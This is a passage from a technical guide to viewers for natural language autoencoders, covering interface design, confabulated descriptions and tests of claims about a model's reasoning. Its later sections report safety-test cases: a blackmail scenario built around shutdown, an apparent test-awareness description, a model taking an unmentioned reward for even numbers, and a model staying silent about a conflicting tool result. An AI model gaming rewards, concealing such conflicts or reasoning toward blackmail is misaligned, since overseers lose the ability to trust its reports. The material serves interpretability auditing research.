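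The verbalizer methods use a text-embedding model to turn the description and the label into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. Lin and Chanin suspect that the reconstructor method has a conceptual error, perhaps a missing step that would bring the two vectors into the same region of activation space. A plausible cause is that the reconstructor produces a whole activation, including what all activations share, whereas an SAE direction is only one component of an activation. Subtracting the mean activation first might therefore help.

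The verbalizer methods measure whether two texts agree, which is a weaker test than predicting where the feature is active. If the label and the description are both "the word 'cat'", they will agree perfectly even though both are too broad. A page that displays this score should therefore keep it separate from the simulator's correlation.

### Finding the right component

Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search over more than 50 million features and other vectors, which are too many to browse one by one. One compares the user's query with the labels, and the other runs the user's text through the model and lists the features that respond most. A label search will miss a feature with a bad label, such as the one called "con". Running text through the model avoids that problem, but the user has to think of a suitable text.

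*ConceptViz* (2025) combines the two approaches. A user describes a concept in ordinary language, gets the features with the most similar labels, and checks whether those features activate on texts about the concept. The user can also steer the model with a feature and compare the outputs. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents Concept Explorer, which arranges features on a map by similarity so users can start with a broad area and zoom in.

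SAEfarer, a notebook tool from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), starts from a classifier's mistakes and ranks features by their relationship to its predictions and errors. It also displays each feature's activation rate, the percentage of texts in which the feature is active on at least one token. This rate can be much higher than the percentage of tokens on which the feature is active. For example, a feature active on a random 1% of tokens will appear in about 63% of 100-token texts. The viewer should label the rate as a percentage of texts or of tokens.

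### Viewers between the two layouts

Transluce's observability interface also uses Choi and colleagues' labels, and it combines elements of the two layouts. The user starts from something the model did, as on a transcript page, and reads the labels of the neurons that influenced it, as on a component page. The user can then edit a group of related neurons together, such as those associated with a misleading cue, to try to change the behaviour.

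The main risk is that a neuron's label, written from other texts, may not fit the text the reader is inspecting. Choi and colleagues wrote their labels from each neuron's strongest responses, but found that the behaviour they were studying sometimes depended on weaker responses, which the labels might not describe. A reader who finds the right neuron could therefore still be misled by its label.

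Highlighting the tokens on which a component is active makes it easier to spot a label that doesn't match them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this highlighting in a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. The user pastes in the text and gets a verdict, with a card for each of the most influential features. Each card shows the feature's label, the label's score, the feature's contribution to the verdict and its frequency in human and AI training texts. Hovering over a card leaves only that feature's tokens highlighted, so the user can compare them with the label.

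### Transcript pages

A transcript page for an NLA has no top snippets to compare a description with, so the reader must rely on the text, other descriptions and the score. Neuronpedia's NLA page offers several prepared conversations, including one about planning a rhyme and one about a secret word, as well as free chat with Gemma or Llama. The page displays a warning beside the space for the description that the description may be incorrect.

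Users can choose tokens by hand or have them selected automatically, and they can hide special tokens. Hiding special tokens makes a conversation easier to read but removes the markers at the start of the assistant's turn, which are among the most informative tokens to inspect. Automatic selection saves effort but leaves most tokens without a description. The page should mark those tokens clearly, or a reader may assume that the verbalizer was run on them and found nothing.

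Text after the selected token also needs different formatting, such as dimming, so that readers can tell a correct prediction of later text from a quotation of earlier text. For example, the activation at the line break after "grab it" can't depend on the second line of the couplet, but a reader who can see that line may forget this and treat "rabbit" in the description as a summary of the text.

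### Excerpts, samples and neighbours

The walkthroughs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put a transcript next to its descriptions, and clicking a highlighted token opens an excerpt with the important phrases emphasised. This suits a paper, where the reader wants to follow an argument without reading 500 tokens per click. Excerpts are risky in a research tool because they leave out most of the mistakes. Someone who sees "rabbit" but not the invented line about a white jacket will probably trust the verbalizer too much. An excerpt should expand into the full description with one click, and the viewer should show who or what selected the excerpt.

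Showing a single sample causes a similar problem. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a correct theme in 90% of its samples and a particular invented detail in 30%. A reader whose one sample includes the invented detail can't tell that most other samples would omit it. With three independent samples, the theme has a 73% chance of appearing in all three, while the detail has a 2.7% chance. Variation between samples is a good reason to doubt a claim, though a consistent claim can still be false because a verbalizer can make the same error repeatedly.

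Three Claude descriptions come to about 1,500 tokens, which is a lot to read for every click. A practical layout would open one description in full and list the headings of the others beside it. The viewer should pick the open description by a rule set in advance, such as always using the lowest seed. If it opened the sample with the highest score, it would favour details that help reconstruction, even false ones.

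Descriptions of neighbouring tokens can change how a reader interprets a claim in one description. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The description at the reported answer referred to deception, which on its own could suggest that the model had planned to deceive. The descriptions of the preceding tokens didn't mention deception, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy when it gave the answer and hadn't planned to deceive beforehand. A viewer that puts neighbouring descriptions in columns lets the reader see where a claim begins and ends, and whether it recurs.

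### Source text, editing and search

Long descriptions are easier to check when the viewer breaks them into claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues include an interactive table that breaks down a description of a text about Korean history. Each row shows a claim, how specific it is, a verdict on whether the text supports it, how closely it relates to the text, how many nearby descriptions repeat it, and how much the reconstruction error changes without it. Clicking a cell opens the details of the judge model's assessment.

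A working viewer should also link each verdict to the passage behind it, because the judge, Haiku 4.5, sometimes puts claims in the wrong category. The verdicts need a category for claims the text can't settle. With only "supported" and "unsupported", a judge would have to label both the plan to end on "rabbit" and the invented white jacket "unsupported", although only the jacket is a claim about what the text contains. The table should also preserve words such as "likely", which can disappear when a model rewrites a sentence as a claim.

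Users can quickly compare two inputs by editing the text. Neuronpedia originally let users edit only their own messages, and Lin and Chanin later extended this to the assistant's. In their example, they change "cat" to "dog" in a reply and request a description of the new token. An auditor could similarly replace "vodka" with "champagne" and see whether the descriptions still mention Russian.

Any two descriptions will differ somewhat because of sampling, and a reader comparing descriptions from before and after an edit may attribute the difference to the edit. Several samples from each version make this mistake less likely. The model didn't write the edited reply, so the viewer should keep the original beside it and mark every description that came from the edited version. Changing one token can affect all the activations after it, so descriptions of later tokens need to be generated again.

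Search lets an auditor find a theme without reading every description, but a list of hits can make the theme seem more common than it is. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched descriptions of five transcripts in which Opus 4.6 switched languages, they counted mentions of the language it switched to and of other foreign languages. Mentions of the other languages stayed near zero, which ruled out the possibility that the descriptions mentioned foreign languages in general. A search page could support this kind of comparison by plotting hits along the transcript, showing how many descriptions were searched, and letting the user add comparison terms.

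An exact-word search can also return descriptions that use the word in a different sense. Searching for "evaluation" would return both "This is a safety evaluation context" and "careful evaluation of multiple sources", which came from descriptions of Opus 4.6 during tests. The researchers' grader counted only the first as a sign that the model suspected a test. A search by meaning might separate the two, and would also find wordings the auditor hadn't thought of. But it always ranks something first, even when no description is relevant, so the auditor still has to open the results and read them in context.

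### A score for each line

*NLA v3*, a community explorer for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, displays a score for each part of a description. Clicking a token produces a list of short lines in order of importance. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the first line, then from the first two, and so on. A bar beside each line shows the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by the lines up to that point.

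The lines come in a useful order because of how the developer trained the NLA. During reinforcement learning, the software cut each description at a random length between 1 and 120 tokens before scoring it. If every length is equally likely, the token at position j survives the cut with probability

(121 − j) / 120

The tenth token is kept 92.5% of the time and the hundredth only 17.5%, so the verbalizer earns more reward by putting the most useful information early. *NLA ordered-features*, a related model for Qwen3-8B, uses the same idea, but each description has about ten features and the cut falls between them.

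These bars would be less informative for an ordinary NLA. Its reconstructor has trained mainly on complete descriptions, so a low score for the first line could mean either that the line contains little information or that the reconstructor has rarely trained on such short texts. In NLAs whose descriptions cover the final token last, most of the increase in score would also come at the end.

The bars can help a reader decide when to stop reading, but they don't show which lines are true. Here is an invented example for the word "drove" in "The ferry was cancelled again, so we drove to the next port."

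| k | Line k | FVE from the first k lines | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final word "drove", destination expected | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Journey with a change of plan | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 3 | Cancelled flight | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 4 | First-person account | 0.67 | 0.01 |

"Cancelled flight" is false, but it raises the score more than the true line below it because a cancelled flight resembles a cancelled ferry. Each increase also depends on the lines before it, so another true line that repeated the change of plan would add almost nothing. A bar for "cancelled ferry" in place of "cancelled flight" would check the detail more directly, though the reconstructor's output may be nearly the same for both.

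The explorer also has a slider that adds a known trait to the activation before the verbalizer describes it. The choices are sycophancy, neuroticism and yellow. If v is the activation, d̂ is the trait's direction with length one and r is the slider's setting, the verbalizer receives

v + r · ‖v‖ · d̂

The trait typically enters the list at an r of about 0.3 and reaches the top line by about 1. Past 2, it dominates the activation. These values indicate roughly how strong a trait has to be before the verbalizer reports it, so a weaker trait could be present without appearing in the list. The slider changes the vector that the verbalizer receives but not the target model's computation, so it provides no evidence about how the trait affects the model's behaviour.

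### Interface research with ordinary users

Most of the viewers above come with no evidence about how their layout affects readers. One exception is a chat interface from the MIT Media Lab, tested on 246 people in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Neuronpedia lists a release from the same lab called Drift Calibrator, which is probably a version of this work.

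The interface displays scores for six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, instead of written descriptions. For each trait, the researchers computed a direction v by taking the average activation during responses with the trait and subtracting the average during responses with the opposite trait. The raw score for an activation a is its projection onto that direction, a · v / ‖v‖², which the software rescales for display. The software uses the activation at the last token of the user's message, so the display updates before the reply begins.

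A circular chart displays the current scores, and a panel below it plots one trait over the conversation. Selecting a past turn in the panel restores that turn's chart and scrolls the chat to its message. Similar linking would suit an NLA viewer, since a search hit is much easier to judge when clicking it opens the surrounding text.

Karny and colleagues compared this updating chart with a static chart, computed once from the system prompt, and with no chart. After a ten-minute chat, participants rated the chatbot on each trait, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the model's average scores. People with either chart had smaller errors than people without one (an effect size of 0.36 standard deviations), and errors were smaller with the updating chart than with the static one (0.32). Participants found the static chart clearer but consulted the updating one more often.

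One participant with a static chart rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as they had predicted before the chat, even though the chatbot had scored strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. A viewer that keeps showing an old description after the text has changed could anchor its readers in the same way.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the correct answers came from the scores that the charts displayed. Participants had to combine information from many turns, so they couldn't simply copy a single reading, but those with a chart still had information about the answer that the others lacked. One participant ignored the updating chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating. The study counted this as a large error because the empathy score was negative on every turn, even though the researchers agree that the replies seemed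 supportive. The participant may have missed something hidden, or the score may have measured empathy poorly in that conversation. The researchers had validated the scores on prompts written to express different levels of each trait, which supports the measure in general but doesn't show whether it was accurate in this conversation.

The interface also helps people notice shifts they might otherwise miss. After each turn, it identifies the trait whose score has moved most, adds a message to the chat and makes the matching parts of the display pulse. But some trait always moves most, even in an uneventful conversation. An NLA viewer that highlights changes between descriptions should therefore highlight only those above a threshold, preferably based on how much repeated descriptions of the same activation differ.

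### A minimum specification

A basic transcript viewer for an NLA needs the following elements:

| Element | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact tokens, with an option to display special tokens | Some of the most informative activations are at tokens that a normal chat window hides. |
| A clear mark on the selected token, with later text dimmed | The activation can't depend on later text, so a match with that text is a prediction. |
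| Different formatting for tokens without descriptions, and a note of how the viewer chose the others | Readers might otherwise take a gap for a negative result. |
| The target model, layer and NLA version, with a link to the stored record | A description applies to one activation, and others need these details to reproduce it. |
| The full description, with any excerpt marked inside it | Excerpts tend to hide the mistakes that would make a reader cautious. |
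| At least three samples | Details that change between samples deserve less trust. |
| Descriptions of neighbouring tokens in adjacent columns | The reader can see where a claim starts and avoid mistaking a late reaction for a plan. |
| Each claim beside the relevant source text, with a category for claims the text can't settle | Invented quotations become obvious, and claims about the model's plans don't count as errors merely because the text doesn't mention them. |
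| The reconstruction score, beside the score for the same description against another snippet's activation | The comparison indicates whether the description fits this activation better than an unrelated one. |
| The original text and descriptions beside any edited version | Readers can compare the two and won't mistake an edited reply for the model's own. |
| Search results with the number of descriptions searched and links to their positions | A few striking hits can come from a very large number of descriptions, and each one needs its context. |
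| A short warning beside every description | Fluent text looks reliable, and a warning on a separate help page is easy to miss. |

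## Reading descriptions and checking them against the text

Readers can expect most of the specific statements in a viewer's descriptions to be wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare descriptions from Anthropic's four released NLAs with the text before the selected token. Depending on the NLA, 76% to 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. Yet a second judge, which saw only the descriptions, could usually answer questions about the text correctly. A careful reader can separate some of the real information in the descriptions from the invention.

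### Which claims tend to be true

To find out which kinds of claim are reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text like that used in pretraining. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that the text could confirm or refute, then judged whether each was true and how specific it was. Some claims describe a theme, such as historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Others name an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong. The most specific give details, such as supposed quotations.

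Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics. The paper's text gives no percentages, but the group that ran the false warm start later put the rates at about 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. A claim that names anything in particular is therefore probably false. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so the small gap between entities and details may not mean much.

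The released NLAs are less accurate, but their descriptions are still informative:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description's tokens in those claims | Correct answers from the description alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

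The last column averages twelve tasks, such as identifying the text's topic, sentiment or tense. The judge also picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

These error rates depend on what counts as an error. Lek and colleagues call a claim unsupported if the source neither states nor entails it, so a correct guess about the next line could count against the NLA. Bazzani and Mossing calculate accuracy only from claims about the text, leaving out claims about what comes next and claims that nobody can check, so their rates aren't comparable with those of Lek and colleagues.

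In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the description captures the general meaning of the text but gets the details wrong. The source says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the last clause reveals somebody's real name, but gives three incorrect versions of it: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames end in "-ell", as the real one does, so the activation may have contained some information about the spelling.

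### A procedure for reading one description

The following steps take a few minutes per description:

1. Split the description into single claims. Count a claim once however often the description repeats it, and leave contradictory claims as they are instead of reconciling them. Bazzani and Mossing give their judge similar rules for extracting claims about a text's author.
2. Label each claim as a theme, an entity or a detail. Use a separate label for claims about later text or the model's reasoning, because the snippet can't settle them.
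3. Compare each of the other claims with the snippet up to the selected token, and copy out the words that support or contradict it. Lek and colleagues require their judge to quote this evidence, which makes it harder to accept a claim that merely sounds right.
4. Look for the remaining claims at neighbouring tokens and in fresh samples from the same activation.
5. Write down a hypothesis, and what would count against it, before reading the rest of the transcript.

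Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' passage about Korean historical records is a good one to practise on:

| Claim | Type | What to check | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records | Theme | Whether the passage as a whole is about this | Keep it if the passage fits |
| The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | Entity | His name, and other ways of referring to him | Keep it only with a quotation to support it |
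| The text refers to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" | Entity | The title, and translations of it | Reject it, because the passage doesn't mention this source |

Searching the text for a claim's exact words isn't enough to check it. "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, whose name is cut off at the end of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' warm-start example. The Korean title appears in neither that passage nor the one in the table, but the claim would be true for the warm-start passage and is false for the one in the table. The warm-start passage also describes arrests in 1519 that "the king" approved. The king was Jungjong, so a claim that the events took place in his reign would be correct even if the passage never named him.

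Rejecting the claim about the Sillok means only that the passage doesn't mention it. The target model may have been about to mention the Sillok, as a text on Korean records easily might, or the verbalizer may have recognised the subject and added its most famous source. The description alone can't show which happened. A claim can also match the text without reflecting the activation. Denamganaï points out that an activation need not encode every detail of its input, so the verbalizer may have guessed a detail correctly.

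The description at the end of the carrot line is harder to read because it mixes claims about the text with predictions. It describes a "Foolish poetry!" header and a request for help with rhymes, but the prompt contains neither. Four of its five paragraphs misquote the line, each in a different way. The last paragraph gives "rabbit" as the final token, which correctly predicts the rhyme, but the actual final token is the line break after "grab it".

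All five paragraphs mention a rabbit. Under the first step this counts as one claim, because the paragraphs come from a single run of the verbalizer and each can copy from the ones before it. The snippet can't confirm the claim, so it goes into the separate category, where the reader's note might read "At the line break, the model predicts that the next line will end in 'rabbit'." If most fresh samples mentioned a different expected rhyme, that would be evidence against the claim.

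Anthropic similarly advises reading for themes and seeking independent evidence before relying on a finding. Readers can quickly catch inventions like the poetry header by checking the snippet, but they have no equivalent check for a claim that the model suspects a trick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' truth rates cover only claims about the input, so claims about the model's reasoning could be either more or less accurate than those.

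### Neighbouring tokens and fresh samples

Claims that recur at nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim made at the final token. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

How much this helps depends on how reliable the claim was to begin with. Suppose, purely for illustration, that true claims recur 60% of the time and false ones 20%. A detail with a 24% chance of being true would then, if it recurred, have a chance of

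(0.24 × 0.6) / (0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.2) = 49%

A theme that started at 64% would rise to 84%. In this example, a recurring theme is fairly likely to be correct, but a recurring detail still has no more than an even chance of being correct.

Rerunning the verbalizer on one activation and reading descriptions of neighbouring activations test different things. If a claim disappears when the verbalizer runs again on the same vector, it was probably largely due to chance. A claim that survives resampling but doesn't appear at neighbouring tokens may describe something brief, such as the model's plan to write "rabbit" or its reaction to a wrong tool result. These might last only one token, so a reader who discarded every claim that didn't recur at neighbouring tokens would lose some of the most interesting ones.

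When a claim recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring activations, that isn't independent confirmation, because those activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all. The verbalizer's stock phrases will also recur.

Deleting a claim from a description and measuring the reconstruction again adds little, because the reconstructor is only a weak check on single claims. A large drop in reconstruction quality may justify looking at the claim again, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

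### Reading across a whole transcript

The investigation into language switching is the best published example of forming a hypothesis from many descriptions and then testing it. It began with the conversation in which an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions for that conversation mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka".

Across five transcripts, the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Word counts showed that each time, the verbalizer mentioned the language well before the model's first word in it. This ruled out the possibility, which one transcript had left open, that the verbalizer just mentions foreign languages often.

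Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed a theme, the user's supposed first language, that persisted over long stretches of text. They could ignore whatever else the descriptions invented about the user. A simple word count was enough because the question was narrow and the other languages provided a comparison within each transcript.

The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This began early and on weak evidence, so the researchers suspected a fault in training. They predicted that some training examples were only half translated, and later found such examples. These would have taught the model to detect signs of a hidden first language and reply in it.

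This is much stronger evidence than another description mentioning Russian. The hypothesis predicted something specific about the training data, which the verbalizer never receives, and the prediction could easily have been wrong. Removing the examples and retraining the model would be an even stronger test. Since all five transcripts contained a switch, it would also help to know how often the descriptions attribute a foreign language to a user when the model then answers in English.

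### Where false claims come from

The warm start probably causes part of the problem. The prompt invited Claude to include examples from the text, and Claude could quote them accurately because it could see the text. The verbalizer learned to imitate those analyses from a single activation, which may not contain the exact words, so it learned to include quotations even when it can't recover the actual wording.

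The verbalizer is also a capable language model that can fill gaps with its own knowledge. Given an activation that conveys "Korean historical records", it can add a dynasty, a king and a famous chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that it might similarly infer reasoning that the activation doesn't contain. They see this as a disadvantage compared with linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which are too simple to invent such details.

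It is less clear whether reinforcement learning makes these problems worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought it unlikely, since the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat while they trained the Claude NLAs. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open Swiss model, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. FVE correlated with a combined index of the two problems at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models.

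Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly. But the objective does allow the problem, as the false warm start showed. Lek and colleagues' reruns also became more informative as they became less accurate, so stopping training early would remove some errors but also lose useful content.

### Training for fewer false claims

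Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. They took three NLAs that had completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8. The judge received the text before the selected token, four continuations of up to 40 tokens each, and a shuffled group of descriptions. It checked claims about the text against the text and predictions against the continuations, then gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. The total reward was

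reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

With β = 0.0213, the new term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The judge gave the most credit for specific, correct claims and almost none for vague ones. Claims it couldn't check had no effect on the score.

Checkable claims became much more accurate, and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer, from 3.2 to 3.6 on a judge's scale. Most other test results did not get worse.

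An earlier attempt to penalise false claims throughout training had gone wrong. One test text advertised a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA's description placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting", which is true but less informative.

Simple arithmetic suggests why this happens. Suppose a true claim earns one point and a false one loses a point. At the rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, a theme would earn 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 points on average, and a detail 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52. If the verbalizer can't make its details more accurate, perhaps because the activation doesn't contain them, it can raise its reward by leaving them out. Over a long run, it has time to learn to do this thoroughly. A short final phase may avoid the problem because the verbalizer starts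 out writing specific descriptions and has only 50 steps to unlearn this.

Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the text could also bias descriptions away from information that only the activation contains. A description has limited space, and a judge rewards a correct remark about genre but not a remark about the model's suspicions, which it can't check. The one clear decline in Bazzani and Mossing's tests fits this concern. After the extra training, the NLAs were less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations and that were absent from the original text.

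Lek and colleagues' own method, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction task instead and never shows the text to a judge during training. It addresses a blind spot in the ordinary reward. When all activations have length one, the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve from a description is

2 − 2‖m‖

where m is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A description that says "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do. The best possible error is 2 with or without the description, so a true and useful statement earns nothing.

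In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and its task is to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" settles the matter and earns a reward. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower than in the ordinary reruns for all three models:

| Target model | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
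|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative overall, though they became somewhat worse at predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus. Even the best of these NLAs makes more unsupported claims than supported ones. The LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* also changes the reward, but its full paper is still in preparation.

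### The reader's own mistakes

Readers can misjudge descriptions even when they follow a careful procedure. An NLA's false claims are persuasive because they are as fluent and confident as its true ones. People tend to remember a striking excerpt and forget the dull or contradictory text around it. A generous reader may accept a near miss, such as "rehabilitation marketing" for a text about gym equipment, because both involve exercise. Anyone who knows how a transcript ends will find hints of the ending in earlier descriptions.

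A blind matching test guards against much of this. The software picks 20 descriptions at random and shows the reader each one with four snippets, one of which produced it. The reader chooses a snippet, notes which claim in the description decided the choice, and sees the answers only after finishing all 20. Guessing would give about five correct answers, and would give nine or more only 4% of the time.

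The wrong snippets have to be similar to the right one. Descriptions usually name the final token, so all four snippets should end in the same word. Otherwise the reader can match the description to its snippet by that word alone. The snippets should also share a genre and subject. For the sentence about the cancelled ferry, good alternatives would be sentences about a cancelled flight and a cancelled train, each ending with "so we drove".

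Denamganaï's results show that a test can easily mislead when the alternative descriptions are very different from the right one. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with its reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from other conversations. Against copies of itself with one claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", its win rate averaged only 60.2% across conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

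The 60.2% may understate how well the NLA conveys true details, because Denamganaï counts the NLA's own description as the true one. If this NLA makes as many unsupported claims as Anthropic's for the same model, many comparisons may have been between two false claims, and no reader could reliably pick the one counted as true. The perfect score shows that a description can identify its conversation, but not that any particular claim in it is true.

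Lek and colleagues' contrasting pairs suggest a harder test for human readers. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words but differ in who lent the book. The target model processes both sentences, the verbalizer describes each, and the reader matches the descriptions to the sentences. With 20 pairs, 15 correct answers would be good evidence that the descriptions convey who did what, since a reader who guessed would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. Detecting a weaker effect takes many more pairs, about 190 for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from guessing.

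The notes on which claim decided each choice matter as much as the total score. If a reader gets 18 out of 20 but nearly always relied on the genre, the test supports the NLA's claims about genre but gives little evidence for its other claims.

A similar test works for a hypothesis about a whole transcript. In the language-switching case, a colleague could mix descriptions from the conversation that ended in Russian with descriptions from similar conversations that stayed in English. The reader would mark every description that attributes a foreign first language to the user, without knowing which conversation it came from or how that conversation ended. If the reader marked descriptions equally often in both groups, the excerpts that first suggested the hypothesis were probably just the memorable ones.

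## Testing claims about the model's internal reasoning

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, it decided against blackmail and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the generated descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

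The snippet shows that the scenario is contrived, but not whether the model suspected anything. The model may not have noticed, and a capable verbalizer could have produced the phrase from the subject alone. Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of claims: those that the conversation can confirm or refute, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance", those that only the activation can confirm or refute, and those about the whole computation, including what the model plans or intends. Readers can check only the first kind, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's plans and intentions.

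Researchers have tested claims about a model's internal reasoning by changing the activation and observing the output, by comparing the descriptions with the results of an unrelated method, and by changing the situation and checking whether the descriptions change as predicted.

### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so a researcher can edit a description and see what the edit amounts to as a vector. Write h for the original activation, z for its description and z′ for the edited description. The direction of the edit is

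Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

The researcher adds this direction to the target model's activation at the same token and layer:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α is the strength of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. At α = 0.5, a push at right angles to h turns the activation by about 27 degrees. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes errors they share, leaving mostly the effect of the edit. If the description was right about what the activation does, the model's output should change in line with the edit.

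Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the carrot couplet. In the description at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered at that token only. Opus 4.6 originally compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit", and after steering it wrote "a ferocious mouse". Steering worked about half the time. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common. The two words together ended fewer than 80% of the lines because some completions became partly incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

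Direct patching, a more precise version of the test, replaces the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed.

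Patching inserts the edit at roughly the strength the reconstructor gives it, whereas steering can exaggerate it. The Opus 4.6 result therefore shows that steering towards "mouse" at the line break can change the rhyme, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that activation. The evidence for Haiku 3.5 is much stronger.

Another weakness of the couplet test is that the edit put "mouse" and "house" into the description, so the steering may simply have made those words more likely. A second case avoids this problem. The system prompt contains a line of code that awards 0.2 points for an even number, and the user asks for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention that even numbers earned a reward and that this might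 be an alignment test.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the ">" that closes the code's tag. They averaged the resulting direction over five descriptions, steered the model with it at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times with fresh descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, with a larger increase than a random vector produced, and every answer was still a number. The edit changed only whether even numbers were rewarded or penalized, so it can't have worked by directly making the words of the answer more likely.

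The behaviour is fragile, though. Small details of the prompt and even numerical differences in the computation could switch Opus 4.6 between odd and even answers, and a larger reward in the code produced more even ones. The experiment also doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API. Because the model switches so easily, a small perturbation may be enough to change its answer, so the random vector is an essential comparison.

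A viewer that includes this test should record the length of Δ before rescaling it. The formula rescales every Δ to the same length, so an edit that barely changed the reconstruction steers the model as strongly as one that changed it a lot, even though the smaller edit's direction may be mostly noise. Šekrst and Geld recommend marking a clause as unverified if editing it leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and steering only when the reconstruction changes.

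### Checking against an unrelated method

The rigged calculation tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and later used that answer instead of the tool's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. Both the early answer and the tool's result contributed to the final answer, but the early answer contributed more. The graph doesn't use the verbalizer, so it would be unlikely to match the verbalizer's description if that description were wrong.

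The graph supports only part of the descriptions. They also mentioned deception at the reported answer, and the graph provides no evidence about that. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but instructed the model to report results accurately. The mention of deception could reflect this theme of concealment rather than anything the model was doing.

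An attribution graph is also only an estimate. Šekrst and Geld describe earlier research on Haiku 3.5 that tested a graph by changing the model's active features. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The equivalent test for the calculator would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether the model reports 492.

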